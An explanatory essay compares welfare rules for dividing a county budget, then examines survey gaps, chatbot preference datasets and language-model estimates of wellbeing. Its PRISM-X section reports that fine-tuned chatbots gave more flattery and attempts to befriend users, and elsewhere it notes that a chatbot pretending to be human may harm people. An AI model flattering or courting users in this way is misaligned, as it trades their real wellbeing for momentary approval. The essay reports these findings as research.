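Even if the council could measure every resident's wellbeing perfectly and left nothing out of its formula, it would still need a rule for combining the results, because almost every budget helps some residents at the expense of others. Several reasonable rules can lead to different budgets from the same figures.

### Three plans for one county

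The county can be divided into three equal groups: commuters, families in the market town, and people in remote villages like Nell's. The system forecasts how well each group would live under three plans, on a scale from 0 to 10. Plan A puts most of the money into main roads, and the forecast scores are 10, 8 and 2, in that order. Plan B moves some of the money to buses and village halls, for scores of 8, 7 and 4. Under Plan C, every group scores 5.

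| Rule | Formula | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | u₁ + u₂ + u₃ | 20 | 19 | 15 | A |
| Nash product | u₁ × u₂ × u₃ | 160 | 224 | 125 | B |
| Prioritarian | √u₁ + √u₂ + √u₃ | 7.40 | 7.47 | 6.71 | B |
| Maximin | smallest of u₁, u₂, u₃ | 2 | 4 | 5 | C |

*Utilitarians* add up everyone's wellbeing, because they think a point is worth the same whoever has it. If the council moved from A to B, commuters would lose 2 points and families 1, while villagers would gain only 2, so the total would fall. The political philosopher John Rawls objected that adding treats a society like a single person. Someone may sensibly put up with a bad year for the sake of two good ones, because she will enjoy them herself, but Nell gets nothing out of the commuters' faster journeys.

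*Maximin* selects the plan under which the worst-off do best. Rawls argued that nobody deserves the circumstances they are born into, so the people at the bottom should be able to accept how a society divides things. He applied the rule to goods such as income and opportunity, not to wellbeing itself. In its pure form the rule is hard to accept, since the council would have to keep plan C even if another plan gave the groups 10, 10 and 4.9.

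The *Nash product* comes from the mathematician John Nash's theory of bargaining and depends on proportional changes. Moving from A to B doubles the villagers' wellbeing, while commuters keep 80% of theirs and families 87.5%. Since 2 × 0.8 × 0.875 = 1.4, the product rises by 40%. In Nash's theory, each number is a party's gain over reaching no deal, so the rule suits a council looking for a plan that all three groups might accept.

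But someone has to decide what counts as a score of zero, and multiplying the scores makes Nash welfare very sensitive to small changes near that point. Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, points out that this can make estimates of Nash welfare from data unstable. If three groups score 10, 10 and 0, the geometric mean (the cube root of the product) is 0. A survey error of 0.1 in the last score would raise it to about 2.2.

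A *prioritarian*, in Derek Parfit's term, thinks that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. The formula therefore transforms each wellbeing score with a function that flattens as it rises, such as the square root, before adding the results. Raising villagers from 2 to 4 adds 0.59 to the total, while raising commuters from 8 to 10 adds only 0.33. Someone who cared only about gaps between people would have to say that 2 for everyone is as good as 5 for everyone. Prioritarians avoid this awkward result because they don't object to gaps as such.

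In *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) use a similar example to argue against fairness measures based only on equality. One model gives five people a benefit of 0.8 each, and another gives them 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3. The first model scores better on an equality measure, although four of the five people do clearly better under the second and the fifth loses only 2.5%.

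### One number behind the four rules

A single formula contains all four rules, either directly or as limits:

W = (1 / (1 − α)) × Σ uᵢ^(1 − α)

The number α (alpha) measures aversion to inequality. At α = 0 the formula is the sum, and at α = 0.5 it ranks plans by the sum of square roots. At α = 1 the formula is undefined, so a sum of logarithms replaces it, which ranks plans exactly as the product does. As α grows without limit, the ranking approaches maximin.

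A small gain for someone at level *u* counts in proportion to u^(−α). At α = 0.5, the same small gain counts twice as much for a villager at 2 as for a commuter at 8. Of the three plans, A is best when α is below about 0.38, C is best when it is above about 5.35, and B is best in between. The council therefore only needs to know which of these ranges α falls in.

Heidari and colleagues set out the standard conditions that lead to this family of formulas. The score must rise when everyone is better off, and it must not depend on which person has which level of wellbeing. People whose wellbeing stays the same must not affect the ranking. Tiny changes in wellbeing must not make the score jump, and multiplying everyone's wellbeing by the same number must not change the ranking. These conditions also allow a negative α, which favours people who are already doing well. To rule out negative values,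 economists add the condition that a transfer from a better-off person to a worse-off one should raise the score, provided it doesn't reverse their positions.

A council could reject some of these conditions. If it wants to put its own residents first, it can't accept a score that ignores people's identities. If it thinks Nell's situation is worse because everyone around her is thriving, it can't accept a score that ignores people whose wellbeing stays the same.

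### What each rule needs to know

Villagers might be reserved and give low scores to lives that are going quite well. In his work on social choice, Amartya Sen sorted welfare rules by how much they depend on whether people use the scale in the same way. The table shows what the county would choose under each of three corrections the council could make to the figures.

| Correction to the figures | Sum | Product | Square roots | Maximin |
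|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | B | B | C |
| Double the villagers' scores | B | B | B | B |
| Add 3 to the villagers' scores | A | A | A | B |
| Replace every score with its square root | B | B | B | C |

Maximin needs *comparable levels*, but the council can stretch the scale in any way, as long as it does so the same way for everyone. The sum needs only *comparable differences*, so adding 3 to the villagers' scores doesn't change its choice. The product needs a true zero for each person but no common unit, so doubling one group's scores never changes its ranking. The prioritarian formula needs the most information, because it requires comparable levels, comparable differences and a zero.

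People compare one person's wellbeing with another's all the time, such as when a parent decides which of two crying children to pick up first. Some economists have denied that anyone can make these comparisons. Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that no observation could show one person's satisfaction to be greater than another's, so any claim that it was greater would be a value judgement. But nobody could stop making these comparisons, and it would be odd to insist that they are all baseless.

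Sen pointed out that rough comparisons are often enough. Nero may have enjoyed the burning of Rome, but no sensible comparison of his pleasure with everyone else's suffering would make the fire good overall. The same approach works for the three plans. If each point on the villagers' scale is worth *k* points on anyone else's, the totals are 18 + 2*k* for A, 15 + 4*k* for B and 10 + 5*k* for C. A utilitarian council should choose A if *k* is below 1.5, B if it is between 1.5 and 5, and C if it is above 5. The council therefore needs only a rough estimate of *k*, unless *k* is close to 1.5 or 5.

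### Arrow's theorem

A designer can't, in general, avoid comparing people by asking them only to rank the plans. Around 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that when there are three or more options, no rule can turn everyone's rankings into one ranking for society, without cycles, and also meet four conditions. The rule must handle any combination of individual rankings, and place one option above another whenever everybody does. It must rank any two options using only how people rank those two, a condition known as the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. Finally, it must not let any single person always get her way.

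Majority voting fails because it can produce a cycle in which every plan loses to another. Suppose commuters rank the plans A, B, C, families rank them B, C, A, and villagers rank them C, A, B. Two of the three groups then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

The county's actual forecasts produce no circle, since commuters and families both rank the plans A, B, C and villagers rank them in reverse. But rankings don't show how much each group gains or loses. The villagers would rank the plans the same way whether plan A left them at 3.9, barely worse than B, or at 0.1, with lives hardly worth living.

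Arrow's independence condition lets society's ranking of plans A and B depend only on how people fare under those two plans, and only on the order in which each person ranks them. The utilitarian sum uses information about wellbeing, so it keeps the first restriction but drops the second. It meets all of Arrow's other requirements. However, Sen showed that measuring the strength of each person's preferences isn't enough. If each person's scale has its own arbitrary zero and unit, Arrow's impossibility result still holds. To avoid it, the council has to compare people with each other or, as with the Nash product, find a true zero for each person.

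### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 John Harsanyi derived a sum from premises that don't mention adding at all. His first premise is that each person has consistent preferences between gambles as well as between certain outcomes. It follows, by an earlier result of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, that someone can assign numbers, or *utilities*, to outcomes so that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The second premise is that society's preferences between gambles are consistent in the same way. The third is that if everyone is indifferent between two prospects, society is too. From these he proved that society's utility must be a weighted sum:

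W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ

If society ranks outcomes by a weighted sum of people's utilities and must prefer whatever everyone prefers, at least one weight must be positive. To make the weights equal, a designer must also assume impartiality and have some way to compare people's utilities.

A gamble involving Nell and her neighbour shows how the theorem counts against other rules. If a coin lands heads, Nell gets a utility of 10 and her neighbour gets 0, and if it lands tails they swap. Each expects 5, so both prefer the gamble to a safe option that gives them 4 each. But the square roots of their utilities add up to 3.16 however the coin lands, and to 4 under the safe option. A council that maximised this sum would choose the safe option, against the wishes of the only two people affected. Prioritarians reply that the gamble is certain to leave one of them with nothing, and that the council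 should care how people's lives turn out, whatever they hoped for beforehand. Overruling both people is a real drawback of prioritarianism, though it may be worth accepting.

The economist Peter Diamond challenged the second premise instead. Suppose the council has one place on a training course, and Nell and her neighbour would benefit equally from it and have equal weights in Harsanyi's formula. The formula gives the same score whether the council gives Nell the place or tosses a coin for it, but most people think the coin is fairer. A defender can reply that fair treatment is part of the outcome and should raise both people's utilities. This answers the objection, but a designer who redescribes outcomes whenever the formula gives an unwelcome answer learns little from it.

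Sen objected that Harsanyi's utilities describe someone's choices between gambles and need not measure wellbeing. Suppose Nell is so cautious that her choices maximise the expected square root of her wellbeing, u. Her utility is then √u, and if everybody is like her, Harsanyi's sum of utilities is √u₁ + √u₂ + … + √uₙ, which is the prioritarian formula. The theorem would then support adding up utilities, but a utilitarian about wellbeing would reject the result. Harsanyi's defenders answer that how much risk someone will take to get an outcome is the best evidence of how much it matters to her. It is some evidence, but people also differ in how they handle risk itself, and the theorem doesn't separate that from how much the outcome matters to them.

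### When the number of people can change

The plans so far have all involved the same residents, but building houses or paying for fertility treatment changes how many residents there are, and familiar formulas then give disturbing results. Total wellbeing is higher for 500,000 people at 1 than for 50,000 people at 8, since 500,000 is more than 400,000, so a sum ranks the larger population above the smaller one. Parfit called this the *repugnant conclusion*. Taking the average avoids it but has a worse problem. If 50,000 people are at 8, adding another 50,000 with good lives at 6 lowers the average to 7, while adding 100 people in torment at −10 lowers it only to 7.96. The average therefore favours adding the people in torment over adding the people with good lives.

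The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved that no complete ranking of populations can avoid every result of this kind. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) retells one of the proofs, which shows that four plausible judgements cannot all be true. It starts with 100 people, each with a wellbeing of 8. The first change raises them all to 9 and adds a great many people at 1, whose lives are just worth living. Nobody has lost anything, so this seems no worse. The second change puts everyone at 2. If enough people were at 1, their gain seems to make up for what the 100 lose. The third change raises everyone to 3, which is clearly better. But most people also think that some small, flourishing population is at least as good as any number of lives at a very low level such as 3. If the original 100 are such a population, the final state is both better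 and no better than the first.

Eckersley concludes that a machine making high-stakes decisions about people's lives shouldn't have one exact objective, because an objective function ranks every outcome and so has to violate at least one of these judgements. He suggests leaving some comparisons undecided or giving them probabilities instead. If the system leaves comparisons undecided, he proves that it must do so for at least two in the circle, because the others would settle a single one. If it uses probabilities, at least one of the *n* judgements in a circle has a chance of 1/*n* or more of being violated. For the four judgements above, that is 25% or more.

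One objection is that most software never changes how many people exist. Eckersley answers that a system allocating doctors' time already trades off life span, quality of life and fertility. His answer fits a hospital better than a county dividing money between roads and halls. He suspects, but doesn't prove, that other competing aims, such as freedom and knowledge, would produce similar impossibility results. He also thinks Arrow's theorem may matter less for AI, because a machine may be able to compare different people's wellbeing, which Arrow's voters could not.

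Eckersley argues that letting the system learn its goal from people doesn't help either, because their answers to a series of comparisons can form the same circle. Another option is to give up one of the four judgements, as the philosopher Michael Huemer does in defending the repugnant conclusion. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build such a choice into a machine while people disagree so much about it. But decisions still have to be made without a formula, and leaving things as they are because the system can't rank the options is one of those decisions.

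A system that assigns probabilities to several objectives and maximises their average is still maximising one exact objective, so uncertainty also helps less than it seems to. Eckersley's proposal avoids this only when the system does something different in doubtful cases. He suggests that it could act when one option is clearly the most likely to be best and otherwise ask a person. That person can't satisfy all four judgements either, but they can decide the case in front of them without fixing the answer to every future case, and others can hold them responsible for the decision. This is a good argument for keeping people involved in decisions about who will exist, but a weaker one against using a formula for a fixed population.

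### How much equality is worth to the British public

For a fixed population, the council could try asking residents what α should be. In *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, Cardiff University researchers Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025) used gambles to ask the British public a version of this question. They recruited 300 people online and analysed 297 responses. Participants first rated the lives of five fictional people, and the median ratings were 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2.

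Participants then chose between a certain outcome and a gamble between a better and a worse one. In the medical questions, the risk was their own. In the policy questions, they chose for a whole population, between a policy that gave everyone the same life satisfaction and one that left most people better off and some worse off. The researchers told them that the policy would affect them too, but not how. The chance of the worse outcome started at 1 in 2 and fell in stages, to as low as 1 in a million, until the participant accepted the risk.

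The acceptance point shows how much more a loss matters to someone than an equal gain. If a participant is indifferent when the chance of losing is *p*, then

λ = (loss in utility) / (gain in utility) = (1 − p) / p

When choosing for themselves, typical participants refused a gamble with a 1 in 2 chance of the worse outcome and accepted one with a 1 in 5 chance, which the researchers recorded as a λ (lambda) of 2.2. When choosing for society, they refused a 1 in 5 chance and accepted 1 in 10, for a λ of 6.1. Of the people who completed the policy gambles that didn't involve death, 87% had an average λ above 1 across them, meaning their answers leaned at least slightly towards equality.

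Cooper and colleagues found no link between these answers and political views. Their evidence is limited, because 141 of the 300 people they recruited supported Labour and only 37 supported Reform UK. Cooper and colleagues (2026) describe the sample as "quasi-representative" in the abstract of the version they published in *Social Indicators Research*.

To estimate how much life satisfaction people would give up for equality, the researchers took its spread in Britain, where the average was 7.45, and calculated what single level would be just as good if everyone had it. Using participants' average utilities, that level was 6.53, a sacrifice of 0.92 points. This is roughly the "one-point reduction" that Cooper, Fredrich and Poortinga reported to a general audience in *Most people would sacrifice some life satisfaction*. Using median utilities, the sacrifice was 1.76 points. People tend to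 treat tiny probabilities as larger than they are, and a standard correction for this reduces both figures to 0.74 or less. A stronger correction reduces them to 0.36 or less, although nobody has tested either correction on chances below 1 in 100. The study therefore gives good evidence that most participants would give up something for equality, but only a very rough idea of how much.

For Richard Layard and Ekaterina Oparina's *What is the public's social welfare function?* (2026), the polling company YouGov asked 2,068 British adults to suppose that raising someone's life satisfaction from 2 to 3 is worth 100, and to say how much each later step is worth.

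| Step | 2→3 | 3→4 | 4→5 | 5→6 | 6→7 | 7→8 | 8→9 | 9→10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median answer | 100 | 83 | 80 | 72 | 69 | 60 | 50 | 49 |

These answers give an α of 0.48, which is close to taking the sum of square roots. They would also change how officials count WELLBYs. Raising 1,500 people from 8 to 9 produces more WELLBYs than raising 1,000 people from 2 to 3, but with these weights the first gain is worth 75,000 and the second 100,000.

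Respondents found the task hard. About 21% said the questions made no sense at all, and α for this group was −0.10, because many gave every step the same value. Among those who said the questions made complete sense, α was 0.61. Answers couldn't go above 100, so nobody could say that a later step mattered more than the first.

### Can survey answers settle the weights?

Layard and Oparina report that raising someone from 8 to 10 is worth more than half as much as raising someone from 2 to 4 in their own survey, but only about 2% to 13% as much in the Cardiff study. The gap may come from the method, since people in studies of income also show much stronger aversion to inequality when they choose between whole societies than when they judge a transfer between two people. Costa-Font and Cowell (2025), who compared two methods in England in *Specific egalitarianism*, call the choice of method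 "far from trivial".

Even so, both typical respondents would choose plan B. On Layard and Oparina's figures, the villagers gain 183 and the other two groups lose 159 in moving from A to B. In moving from B to C, the villagers gain 80 and the others lose 342. The median Cardiff participant, averaged over the gambles that didn't involve death, gave losses four times the weight of equal gains. If the value of each step falls smoothly, this makes each step worth half as much as the one below it. When the villagers' step from 4 to 5 is worth 16, the others lose 26 in moving to C, so B is still the better plan. For choices like this one, the council can use public opinion without deciding which survey is more accurate.

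Neither survey shows why people favour the worst-off. They might think that a step from 2 to 3 improves someone's life more than a step from 9 to 10. Or they might think the steps are the same size but that helping people in misery matters more. Only the second reason supports prioritarianism, since a utilitarian can accept the first. This matters in practice because a designer who first converts survey scores into true wellbeing and then applies an α of 0.48 may give the worst-off priority twice for the same reason.

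The Cardiff study offers some evidence that fairness plays a part. If people disliked inequality only because they might end up at the bottom, they should be equally cautious in the medical and policy questions. But 73% were more cautious when choosing for society. They may care about equality, or they may just be more careful with other people's lives.

People also judge inequality by its cause, which all four formulas ignore. Moneycab's *Glück oder Verdienst* reports on a University of Zurich study in which 65,000 people in 60 countries decided whether real workers should receive a bonus for performance or by lottery. On average, participants accepted inequality more readily when it came from work than from luck, but those in China and India were much more willing to accept luck as the cause. A formula based only on levels of wellbeing gives the villagers the same weight whether they are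 isolated because the buses stopped or because they moved there for the quiet.

Layard and Oparina accept that how much weight to give the worst-off is an ethical question with no scientific answer. If a survey found that most residents thought the villagers' suffering mattered less than their own, that would not make them right. The argument for asking residents is democratic, because a council that spends public money should be able to defend its priorities to the public and has no better claim to choose α than its residents do. Cooper, Fredrich and Poortinga want figures like theirs to inform the AI systems that assist decision-makers. In the original study, Cooper and colleagues add that no system that needs such figures should operate without human supervision.

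The council would also have to decide what to do about disagreement. In the Cardiff study, the quarter of participants most averse to inequality gave losses at least 13.7 times the weight of gains, and on the same assumption about steps they would choose plan C. In the YouGov survey, α was 0.14 among people who rated their own lives at 10, which favours plan A, and 0.57 among those who rated theirs at 3 or 4, which favours plan B. If the villagers are less likely than the commuters to answer the council's survey, the weights will reflect the views of the people with the least to gain from B.

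## Whose perspectives are missing from the data, and can they be added?

If few villagers answer the council's survey, the council can compensate by giving each of their answers more weight. This works when the villagers who answered resemble those who didn't, which depends on why some didn't answer.

### How people drop out

A survey begins with a *frame*, the list from which researchers draw the people they will contact. Suppose the county picks 4,000 private addresses from its records and sends each one a letter asking an adult to fill in a form online or request a paper copy. The list omits everyone who lives in a care home, a prison or a barracks, everyone who sleeps rough or on a friend's sofa, and the seasonal farm workers, who live in caravans behind the packing sheds. Of the people who do get a letter, some have no internet connection and some can't read English. Most of the others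 never get round to it, and the county gets 1,000 replies.

These causes overlap, so removing one may achieve little. A translated form does not help a farm worker who never receives it or who does not trust the council with his answers.

Whole countries can be missing too. In *Simulating human well-being with large language models*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) point out that good national surveys of wellbeing are expensive and hard to run in poorer countries, and that some governments doubt their value. Governments can also stop publishing data. In early 2024 the British government announced that it would no longer publish figures on the deaths of homeless people, but it reconsidered after a public outcry.

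Perspectives also go missing when developers train chatbots. Developers pay *annotators* to compare a chatbot's possible replies and pick the better one, and these choices shape how the model behaves. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 115 annotators contributed to HH, an influential dataset that Anthropic released in 2022, and that all its comparisons are in English. HH also does not show which annotator made each choice. Standard training methods do not use that information because they treat annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains.

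### When it is safer to be missing

Some people have good reasons to stay out of the data. During the Second World War, the US Census Bureau gave the army counts of how many Japanese Americans lived on each city block. The counts contained no names, but they helped the army round people up for internment.

A farm worker whose visa has expired runs a similar risk if the council records where he lives and what language he speaks. The council may not intend to pass this on, but it can't make promises for a later council or a national government. It could reduce the risk by collecting less. A farm workers' charity could ask the questions and give the council only the totals, although even a total identifies people when a village has just one family from a particular country.

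The farm workers' wellbeing can count even if they never appear in the database. The council could set aside money before the system divides the rest, and use it to open a free clinic near the farms that doesn't ask for names. The council would have to guess what the workers need, but leaving them out of the formula would also be a guess, because it assumes that no budget affects them.

### What weighting can correct

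Suppose 5,000 residents, or 10% of the county, don't use the internet, and only 20 of the 1,000 replies come from them. They make up 10% of the population but 2% of the respondents, so the council gives each of their answers a weight of

10% / 2% = 5

Everyone else gets a weight of about 0.92, and the offline residents now have their proper share of the county's average. But the council still knows very little about them. If half of the 20 say they are lonely, the usual 95% margin of error is

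1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20) ≈ 0.22

The true figure could easily be anywhere from 28% to 72%. The formula for this range doesn't include the weight, because counting the same answer five times adds no new information. Weighting also makes the figure for the whole county less precise. By the usual approximation, an estimate from the 1,000 weighted replies is about as precise as one from 754 replies that needed no weighting.

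To learn more about the offline residents, the council has to talk to more of them. About 80 replies would halve the margin of error to 11 points, and about 385 would reduce it to 5. If the council sent interviewers to collect 385 replies, the survey would over-represent the group, so each of its answers would need a weight of only about 0.35.

Even 385 replies could mislead if the people who reply differ from those who don't. Someone who requests a paper form, fills it in and posts it is probably less isolated than someone who does none of this. Suppose only one in five offline residents would reply, and 30% of them are lonely, compared with 60% of those who wouldn't. The true rate is then 54%, but the survey will report about 30% however many forms the council sends out. A weight of five makes this worse by giving the unrepresentative answers more influence. Weighting also can't represent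 a group that sends no replies.

### Recording who said what

Weighting is possible only when the data include who gave each answer. Developers typically ask three to five people whether a chatbot's reply is safe, and often keep only the majority's verdict. If 35% of people would call a conversation unsafe, the majority of a random panel of five will call it safe about 76% of the time. If the developer keeps only that verdict, people who use the data can't tell that 35% would disagree.

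*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) contains ratings of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. It keeps every rating, along with the rater's age, gender and ethnicity. In one part of the dataset, 123 Americans each rated the same 350 conversations, and in the other, 173 people in the United States and India each rated some of 990. They answered questions about dangerous content, bias, misinformation, and whether the chatbot took sides on political matters.

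In the American data, Aroyo and colleagues found that Latino raters agreed with each other significantly more than other ethnic groups did on a standard measure of reliability. On two other measures, white raters agreed most and multiracial raters least. A developer who hires one person to speak for each group is assuming that the group's members agree, which is truer of some groups than others. However, the groups were small, and the final analysis included only 13 multiracial raters.

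The researchers dropped 19 of the 123 raters from the final analysis for poor work. Some had rushed, and some had given every conversation the same label. Excluding raters for giving identical labels is sensible, since about half the conversations had an earlier label of "safe" and half "unsafe". But it would also exclude someone who sincerely believed that a chatbot shouldn't discuss any of these subjects. DICES is a benchmark for evaluating chatbots, so it can't show how a model would change if it learned from such varied ratings.

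### What happens when a few people choose for everyone

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes PRISM, a larger dataset of opinions about chatbots in general. In late 2023, the researchers recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples of 300 people each from Britain and the United States that roughly matched the census. Participants described their values and wrote instructions for how an AI should behave. They then had six conversations with language models: two about anything they liked, two about something important to them and two about something controversial where they lived. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and participants rated every answer on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

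The models' rankings depended on who rated them. One of Meta's Llama models fell seven places when only ratings from participants from Asia were counted, and a model from the French company Mistral rose seven places when only those from Africa were counted. Some of this variation is chance, since even random groups of 100 participants produced noticeably different rankings.

The researchers then simulated what would happen if a few people chose one model for everybody. They repeatedly drew small groups from the American sample, found each group's favourite model, and checked how the rest of the sample had rated it. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that others disliked, and groups of men tended to pick models that were worse for everyone else.

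However, groups of 100 white Americans tended to pick models with higher average ratings across the whole sample than representative groups of 100 did, while non-white Americans were worse off with those picks. A developer who judged its panels by average satisfaction would conclude that it should ask only white people. The average hides the loss for the same reason that a sum hides what plan A does to the villagers. No panel would have pleased everyone, since even the model that Americans picked most often had only a 45% chance of being someone's favourite when it appeared beside three others.

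PRISM has gaps too. Every participant spoke English and did paid online tasks, and the sample leans towards white, Western and educated people. Linking each answer to a personal profile also creates the kind of risk the farm worker wants to avoid, because many conversations are about religion, abortion or sexuality. Kirk and colleagues replaced names with codes and forbade users of the data from identifying participants, but they acknowledge that some risk remains.

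PRISM also warns that giving people the replies they prefer may not make their lives better. Someone might enjoy a chatbot that pretends to be human, even if it harms them. PRISM records participants' views, so the council would need another source of data on their wellbeing.

### The answer that nobody offers

Someone can take part in a survey and still have no way to express her view. Suppose a widow tells a chatbot that she is struggling with her loss, and then has to choose the best of four replies. If all four recommend exercise and talking to friends, the data won't show that she wanted a reply that mentioned her faith.

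Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, found that this is common. YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday requests, such as one for travel advice, and picked the best of four replies to each. The researchers had prepared three replies to reflect different values, and the fourth was a language model's ordinary answer.

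Most of the requests tested one of two contrasts that explain much of the variation in the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One is between secular and traditional values, and the other is between self-expression and *survival* values, which emphasise economic and physical security. Participants' choices varied widely within every country and on average fell near the middle of both scales. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models. In English, the models' answers were almost all secular and favoured self-expression. Only 41% of participants scored at least as high on both scales as the lowest-scoring model.

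That percentage probably exaggerates the gap. Each participant answered only about 14 questions on these contrasts, perhaps seven on each. A person who picked among the prepared replies at random would score between about 0.35 and 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1 two times out of three, so part of the variation between people is luck. The main analysis also left out every case where someone preferred the model's ordinary answer. But luck can't explain why all 21 models leaned the same way. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models gave more traditional answers.

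Asking a model for four separate replies rarely produces much variety. On average, a set of four contained a reply with traditional values only 15% of the time and one with survival values 30% of the time. When Zhang and colleagues asked the model to write all four replies together and make them represent diverse values, these figures rose to 60% and 53%. They call the method *negatively correlated sampling*, because including one kind of reply makes another of the same kind less likely.

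They used it to build a public dataset called Community Alignment. Annotators in the same five countries compared replies to their own requests and to requests from the researchers, and explained 44% of their choices in writing. At least ten people judged the replies to each of 2,582 requests, so researchers can see how opinions differ about the same reply.

| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
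|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Typical number of conversations per person | Unknown | 6 | 26 |
| Shows who gave each answer | No | Yes | Yes |

The annotators came from a data-labelling platform, so they don't represent their countries as well as the YouGov samples do. Zhang and colleagues offer subsets that balance age, gender and ethnicity, with 2,215 people in all. No African country is included. A model still wrote the replies, so the new data will also lack any value that the model leaves out when prompted for variety.

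### Does training on wider data change a model?

Zhang and colleagues tested whether more varied replies help a model learn different values. They *fine-tuned* two of Meta's Llama models, meaning they trained the existing models further, using requests from PRISM. They did this separately for each of the four values, such as traditional values, and had another language model pick the reply that best fitted the value. The same judge then compared the fine-tuned models' answers with the originals'. The fine-tuned models did little better than chance when the replies came from ordinary sampling, even with replies from 21 different models, but won roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons when the replies came from negatively correlated sampling.

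This is good evidence that a model can't learn a preference from replies that all express the same values. It is weaker evidence about Community Alignment, because the test didn't use its annotators' choices. The result also depends on the judge recognising each value correctly, which it did about 86% of the time for the first contrast and 78% for the second.

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about real people. In 2025, it invited the original PRISM participants back, and 530 of them, from 52 countries, compared four chatbots without knowing which was which. The first was an ordinary Llama model. The second was the same model fine-tuned on everyone's PRISM ratings, and the third had also learned from each participant's own ratings. The fourth had no extra training but received a written description of the participant, based on either their demographic details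 alone or a fuller summary of their profile and past conversations.

| | Chosen after one reply | Rating compared with the ordinary model (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on everyone's and the participant's own ratings | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Ordinary model | 22.0% | 0 |
| Given a description of the participant | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Training a model on PRISM changes it in ways that the participants like. Most of the benefit came from the pooled ratings, and a participant's own ratings added only about 1.5 points. People who want contradictory things hardly diluted each other's influence, though Kirk and colleagues had expected that they might.

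The experiment doesn't show that PRISM's diversity caused the improvement. The researchers didn't give any model the same amount of training on ratings from a narrow group, such as 1,500 Californians, and such a model might have done just as well. The trained models wrote longer replies, which people tended to prefer, and much of the pooled version's advantage disappeared once the researchers allowed for length. Both trained models' replies also contained more flattery and more attempts to befriend people. Participants rewarded this in a short test, but it may not be good for them over several years. All the judges had taken part in PRISM, so the experiment can't show whether the training helped or harmed people who hadn't.

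A developer who can't reach Nell might instead tell the model that it is talking to a 68-year-old woman who uses a wheelchair, and hope it can predict what she would like. In the experiment, a model given only a person's demographic details earned an average rating of 52, compared with 65 for the model that had learned from the person's own ratings. It scored lower mainly because its replies were shorter, and larger models would probably make better use of the details.

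### Can a language model estimate the wellbeing of people nobody asked?

The council already holds some facts about residents who didn't reply, such as their age and whether they receive disability benefits. It could give these to a language model to predict each person's life satisfaction. Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested this on 64,000 people in 64 countries who answered the World Values Survey between 2017 and 2022. They wrote a short profile of each person from up to 46 facts, including income, health, religion and trust in the police. Four models then used the profile to predict the person's answer to the life satisfaction question, on a scale from 0 to 10.

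For comparison, the researchers used ordinary regression, which uses the survey to estimate how much each fact tends to raise or lower satisfaction. When tested on people whose answers were not used in that estimate, regression was off by 1.37 points on average. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 were off by 1.57, and Gemma 3, the weakest of the four, by 1.80.

The comparison favours regression, because it was fitted to other people's answers from the same countries, while the language models had none of the survey's satisfaction scores. A council that wants to use a language model presumably lacks such answers. A fairer test would fit the regression on data from 63 countries and apply it to the remaining one. But an error of 1.57 is large whatever the comparison, because it is bigger than the gap between most of the groups a council would want to compare.

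The errors were largest for people who rated their lives at 4 or below. For someone at 2, a large error must be an overestimate. Any method that guesses near the middle of the scale will have this problem. Regression had it too, but less severely than the language models. A budget system that relied on these guesses would underestimate the needs of the people it most ought to find.

The models also underestimated how much satisfaction differs between countries. After adjusting for income, health and other personal characteristics, the least satisfied country in the survey was 2.1 points below the United States and the most satisfied was 1.0 above it. The models mostly placed countries within half a point of the United States. They missed the high satisfaction reported in Mexico, Colombia and Peru, and placed Ethiopia, Iraq and Zimbabwe only slightly below average. These errors are systematic,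 so asking the same model for more guesses won't reduce them.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues suggest two reasons for the models' errors. First, the models learn mostly from text from rich countries with good internet access, and their errors were larger for poorer, less connected countries. Second, the models seem to rely on which words often appear together. They overstated the importance of education, which people often write about as a route to a good life, and understated the importance of income and of feeling free to make one's own choices.

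To test the second explanation, the researchers showed the models fake research papers with claims about how imaginary experiences, such as "listening to unicorn voices" or "having a dinosaur companion", affect life satisfaction. They then asked about phrases whose meanings fell between those two. For three of the four models, predictions changed smoothly from one phrase to the next, even though the phrases in between weren't in the papers. When the researchers swapped the claims, the pattern reversed. This shows that the models can generalise from wording alone, though it doesn't prove that wording caused their mistakes about education.

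The researchers also tried to correct one of the errors by telling Claude 3.5 Haiku that people in sub-Saharan Africa tend to be less satisfied with their lives than people in most of the world. Its estimates for Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe moved closer to the survey's, though not all the way. But its errors also changed for countries in Latin America and elsewhere, which the correction hadn't mentioned. A more basic limitation is that someone has to know the right answer before they can supply the correction. In this case, the researchers knew it because people in those countries had been surveyed.

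All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, and much stronger ones have since appeared. Newer models may well make smaller errors, but they are less likely to solve the problem for people hardly anyone has written about. A developer who claimed to have solved it would need new interviews with those people to prove it.

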